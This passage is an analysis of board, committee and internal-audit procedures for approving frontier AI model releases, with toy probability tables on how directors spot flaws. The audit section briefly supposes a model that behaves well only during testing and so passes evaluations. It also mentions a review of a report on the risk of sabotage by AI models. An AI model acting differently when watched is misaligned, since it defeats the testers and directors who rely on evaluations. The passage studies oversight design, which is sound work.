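Because a board's quorum depends on its total number of seats, vacancies can leave it unable to act. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only director left on a three-seat board tried to issue himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year, but the Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do so alone. A committee's quorum depends instead on the number of members still serving. If three of a committee's four members resigned, the fourth could decide alone unless the company's rules prevented it.

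The Delaware Code lets a board name alternates in advance to replace committee members who are absent or disqualified. A company's bylaws may also let the remaining members unanimously appoint another director for that meeting, even if there are too few of them for a quorum. On a committee of two, this would let one member choose the other voter. Naming an alternate beforehand avoids that problem, but as National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* discusses, it is unclear whether an alternate counts as a serving member. If alternates do count, a committee with five members and one alternate would need four people for a quorum instead of three. A board can avoid this doubt by stating the quorum as a number when it sets up the committee.

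### A toy example of scrutiny

These rules determine who can decide on a release, but the decision also depends on whether anyone notices a problem. Suppose a model's safety file contains one serious flaw. If twelve directors skim the file and each independently has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If four directors study the file instead and each has a 50% chance, that rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%.

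These chances are invented, but they show how a few careful readers can do better than many hurried ones. Even two careful readers would find the flaw 75% of the time.

Noticing a flaw doesn't stop a release, however. The next table assumes that everyone attends, that directors object only if they spotted the flaw themselves, and that nobody persuades anyone else:

| Readers | At least one spots the flaw | Enough spot it to defeat an approval | Enough spot it to pass a hold |
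|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve who skim | 72% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Four who study | 94% | 69% | 31% |
| Two who study | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Four who study and eight who skim | 97% | 2% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are deliberately pessimistic, because real directors talk to one another. They show how much depends on whether a director who finds a flaw can convince the others. On a board of twelve, that director may need to persuade five colleagues who missed it. Adding eight hurried voters to four careful ones makes it slightly more likely that somebody spots the flaw, but far less likely that the vote reflects it. A board can prevent this by requiring the committee's favourable recommendation as well as a vote of the full board.

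The table also shows why the wording of the motion matters. With four careful readers, two objectors can defeat a motion to approve release by tying the vote, but a motion to hold release needs three votes to pass.

All of these figures assume that one director missing the flaw doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. But directors who read the same summary, hear the same presentation and have similar backgrounds will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, either all of them spot the flaw or none does. The four careful readers then find it 50% of the time, the same as one careful reader would, and the twelve hurried ones find it only 10% of the time.

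If the executives' briefing leaves out the flaw and the directors see nothing else, neither group can find it. Suppose this happens in one case out of five. Four careful readers would then find the flaw 75% of the time, and twelve hurried ones 57%. Adding more readers could not raise either figure above 80%. To do better, the directors would need another source of information.

### Three designs for an urgent release

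Speed also matters, because directors who take weeks to study a file may in practice lose their influence on the decision. Suppose a board of twelve has a safety committee of four. Staff have finished testing a model, and executives want to release it quickly.

In this illustration, each committee member studies the file for eight hours and meets for two. If the full board has to vote, the other eight directors each spend an hour and a half on the committee's report, and all twelve meet for an hour. If an executive decides, the four committee members each spend three hours on the file, which gives each a 25% chance of spotting the flaw.

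| | Full board approves | Committee decides, board ratifies | Executive decides, committee may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest release | Day 7 | Day 4 | Day 3 |
| Director hours before release | 64 | 40 | 12 |
| Director hours after release | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Chance that a director spots the flaw before release | 97% | 94% | 68% |
| If no one acts | No release | No release | Release goes ahead |

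The first two designs take the same number of hours, but under the second, the board spends 24 of them after the model's public release. This saves the company three days. The full board's extra scrutiny is worth only three percentage points, and less if the other eight directors read a report that repeats the committee's mistakes.

Full-board approval makes most sense for a few releases, so the company needs a rule for which ones qualify. The rule could cover the first model that reaches a new level of risk, or any release of a model's weights. The committee would have to report by day 4, and any member who disagreed would send written reasons directly to all twelve directors. If the committee missed its deadline, the release would wait. The board would need seven directors on day 7. It should also name alternates for the committee in advance, because a substitute who first saw the file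 on the day of the vote would add little scrutiny.

A committee that decides for itself needs a list of cases that it must send to the full board. A tied vote, a missing test or a member's written objection would be good triggers. Ratification also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, or an overdue vote would amount to consent. The company could, for example, restrict the model to a small group of testers if the board had not voted within 14 days. The directors would also need to see the committee's dissents and any evidence from actual use. The studies of committees suggest a further risk with this design, which is that directors who don't expect to decide may have less reason to share what they know.

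Executive decision with a hold is the fastest procedure and needs the most careful rules, because the release goes ahead if the committee does not respond. In this example the committee has 48 hours, which should start only once members have confirmed that they received the complete file, including staff objections. If a member cannot be reached or has a conflict of interest, an alternate should take over before the 48 hours start. Executives should lose the right to use this procedure if staff disagree about the risk or an incident occurred during testing.

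The number of directors needed to impose a hold matters even more. At least one of the four members would spot the flaw 68% of the time, but three would do so independently only 5% of the time. The board could let any member extend the period by 48 hours, with written reasons, and require a majority for a longer hold. It could authorize the executive to release the model only if nobody has asked for an extension. A member who used this power too often could delay every launch, so the board might limit each member to one extension per release.

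A developer could combine the three designs. Routine updates could follow the executive procedure, more capable models could go to the committee, and the most dangerous or irreversible releases could go to the full board. The committee should be able to move any release to a stricter procedure.

### The chair's influence

A chair can improve any of these procedures without an extra vote. The chair can ask members to write down their doubts before they discuss the file, which helps keep their judgements independent. If the chair opens the meeting by supporting the release, members with half-formed concerns may keep quiet. The chair can also ask the least senior member to speak first and make sure a dissenting opinion reaches the board unedited.

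When the full board decides, its chair can weaken the committee's work through the timing of the papers and the order of the agenda. Directors who get the papers an hour before the meeting can do little more than skim them, and a release placed at the end of a long agenda may get little discussion. Giving the release the first hour of the meeting signals that it is still open to debate.

When a committee makes the decision itself, the date of the meeting can determine the result. Suppose two of the four members favour a release and two oppose it. If all four attend, the vote is tied and the motion fails. If the chair calls the meeting on a day when one opponent is travelling, the motion passes two to one. A rule that an alternate must attend in place of an absent member would prevent this only if the chair did not choose the alternate.

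If only the chair can call a meeting under a hold procedure, the chair can let a release go ahead by doing nothing for 48 hours, so any two members should also be able to call one. A chair can also slow a release without a vote by asking for more data. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had done this. The committee should record such requests.

On the German boards in the study by Jenter and colleagues, the chair typically represents shareholders and gets a second vote to break a tie. A Delaware company would have to put such a power in its certificate of incorporation. A second vote would prevent deadlock on a committee of four, but it would also allow the chair and one other member to approve a release that the other two considered unsafe.

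### The case for internal audit

None of these procedures helps much if the evidence is wrong or incomplete. Schuett argues that frontier developers should therefore have internal auditors who report to the board instead of to executives. He gives several reasons to distrust a developer's own model tests. Staff may not test for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often those who built it, and they have reasons to want it released. Most tests also measure what a model does but not why, so a model that behaved well only during testing could pass.

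An auditor could check how staff choose their tests, sit in on their discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only formally. Employees who feared retaliation could approach the auditor, who would not work for the executives but could see confidential information and take employees' concerns to the directors.

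In the toy example, the executives' briefing hid the flaw in one case out of five, and four careful directors found it 75% of the time. Suppose an auditor with separate access to the test results also had a 50% chance of finding it, whatever the briefing contained. Together, the directors and the auditor would find it about 88% of the time, compared with at most 80% for any number of directors relying on the briefing alone.

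Schuett cites research linking internal audit with stronger financial performance, better controls and less fraud, but none of it comes from frontier AI. The link may also exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors.

He acknowledges three main objections:

- Auditors cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flaws could have added weeks or months. His reply is that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
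- Executives can gain influence over auditors informally, even if the auditors report to the board. Outside auditors and independent testers can reduce this risk but would need access to sensitive information.
- Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, which would take time.

More checks can also leave directors worse informed if each provider uses different terms and sends a separate report. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue" and recommends that auditors, model testers and compliance staff coordinate their work.

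In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might do this. They distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date quickly. Governance audits, which cover things like release rules and the power to override them, are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security risks but had not fixed known weaknesses in its systems.

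The same researchers favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive material in-house, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. But restricting what outsiders see limits what they can verify. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the underlying evidence.

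Timing is the hardest problem for release decisions. Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. Even a rapid review, which offers only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. None of the three designs above would leave time for such a review between the end of testing and the release.

Auditors would therefore have to do most of their work earlier, by checking whether the company's tests are sound and whether its briefings match the original results. On the day of a decision, the head of audit could tell the committee which parts of the process the auditors had checked and when, and which faults executives had not yet fixed. An unfixed fault in the tests for a new model could be one of the triggers for referring its release to the full board.
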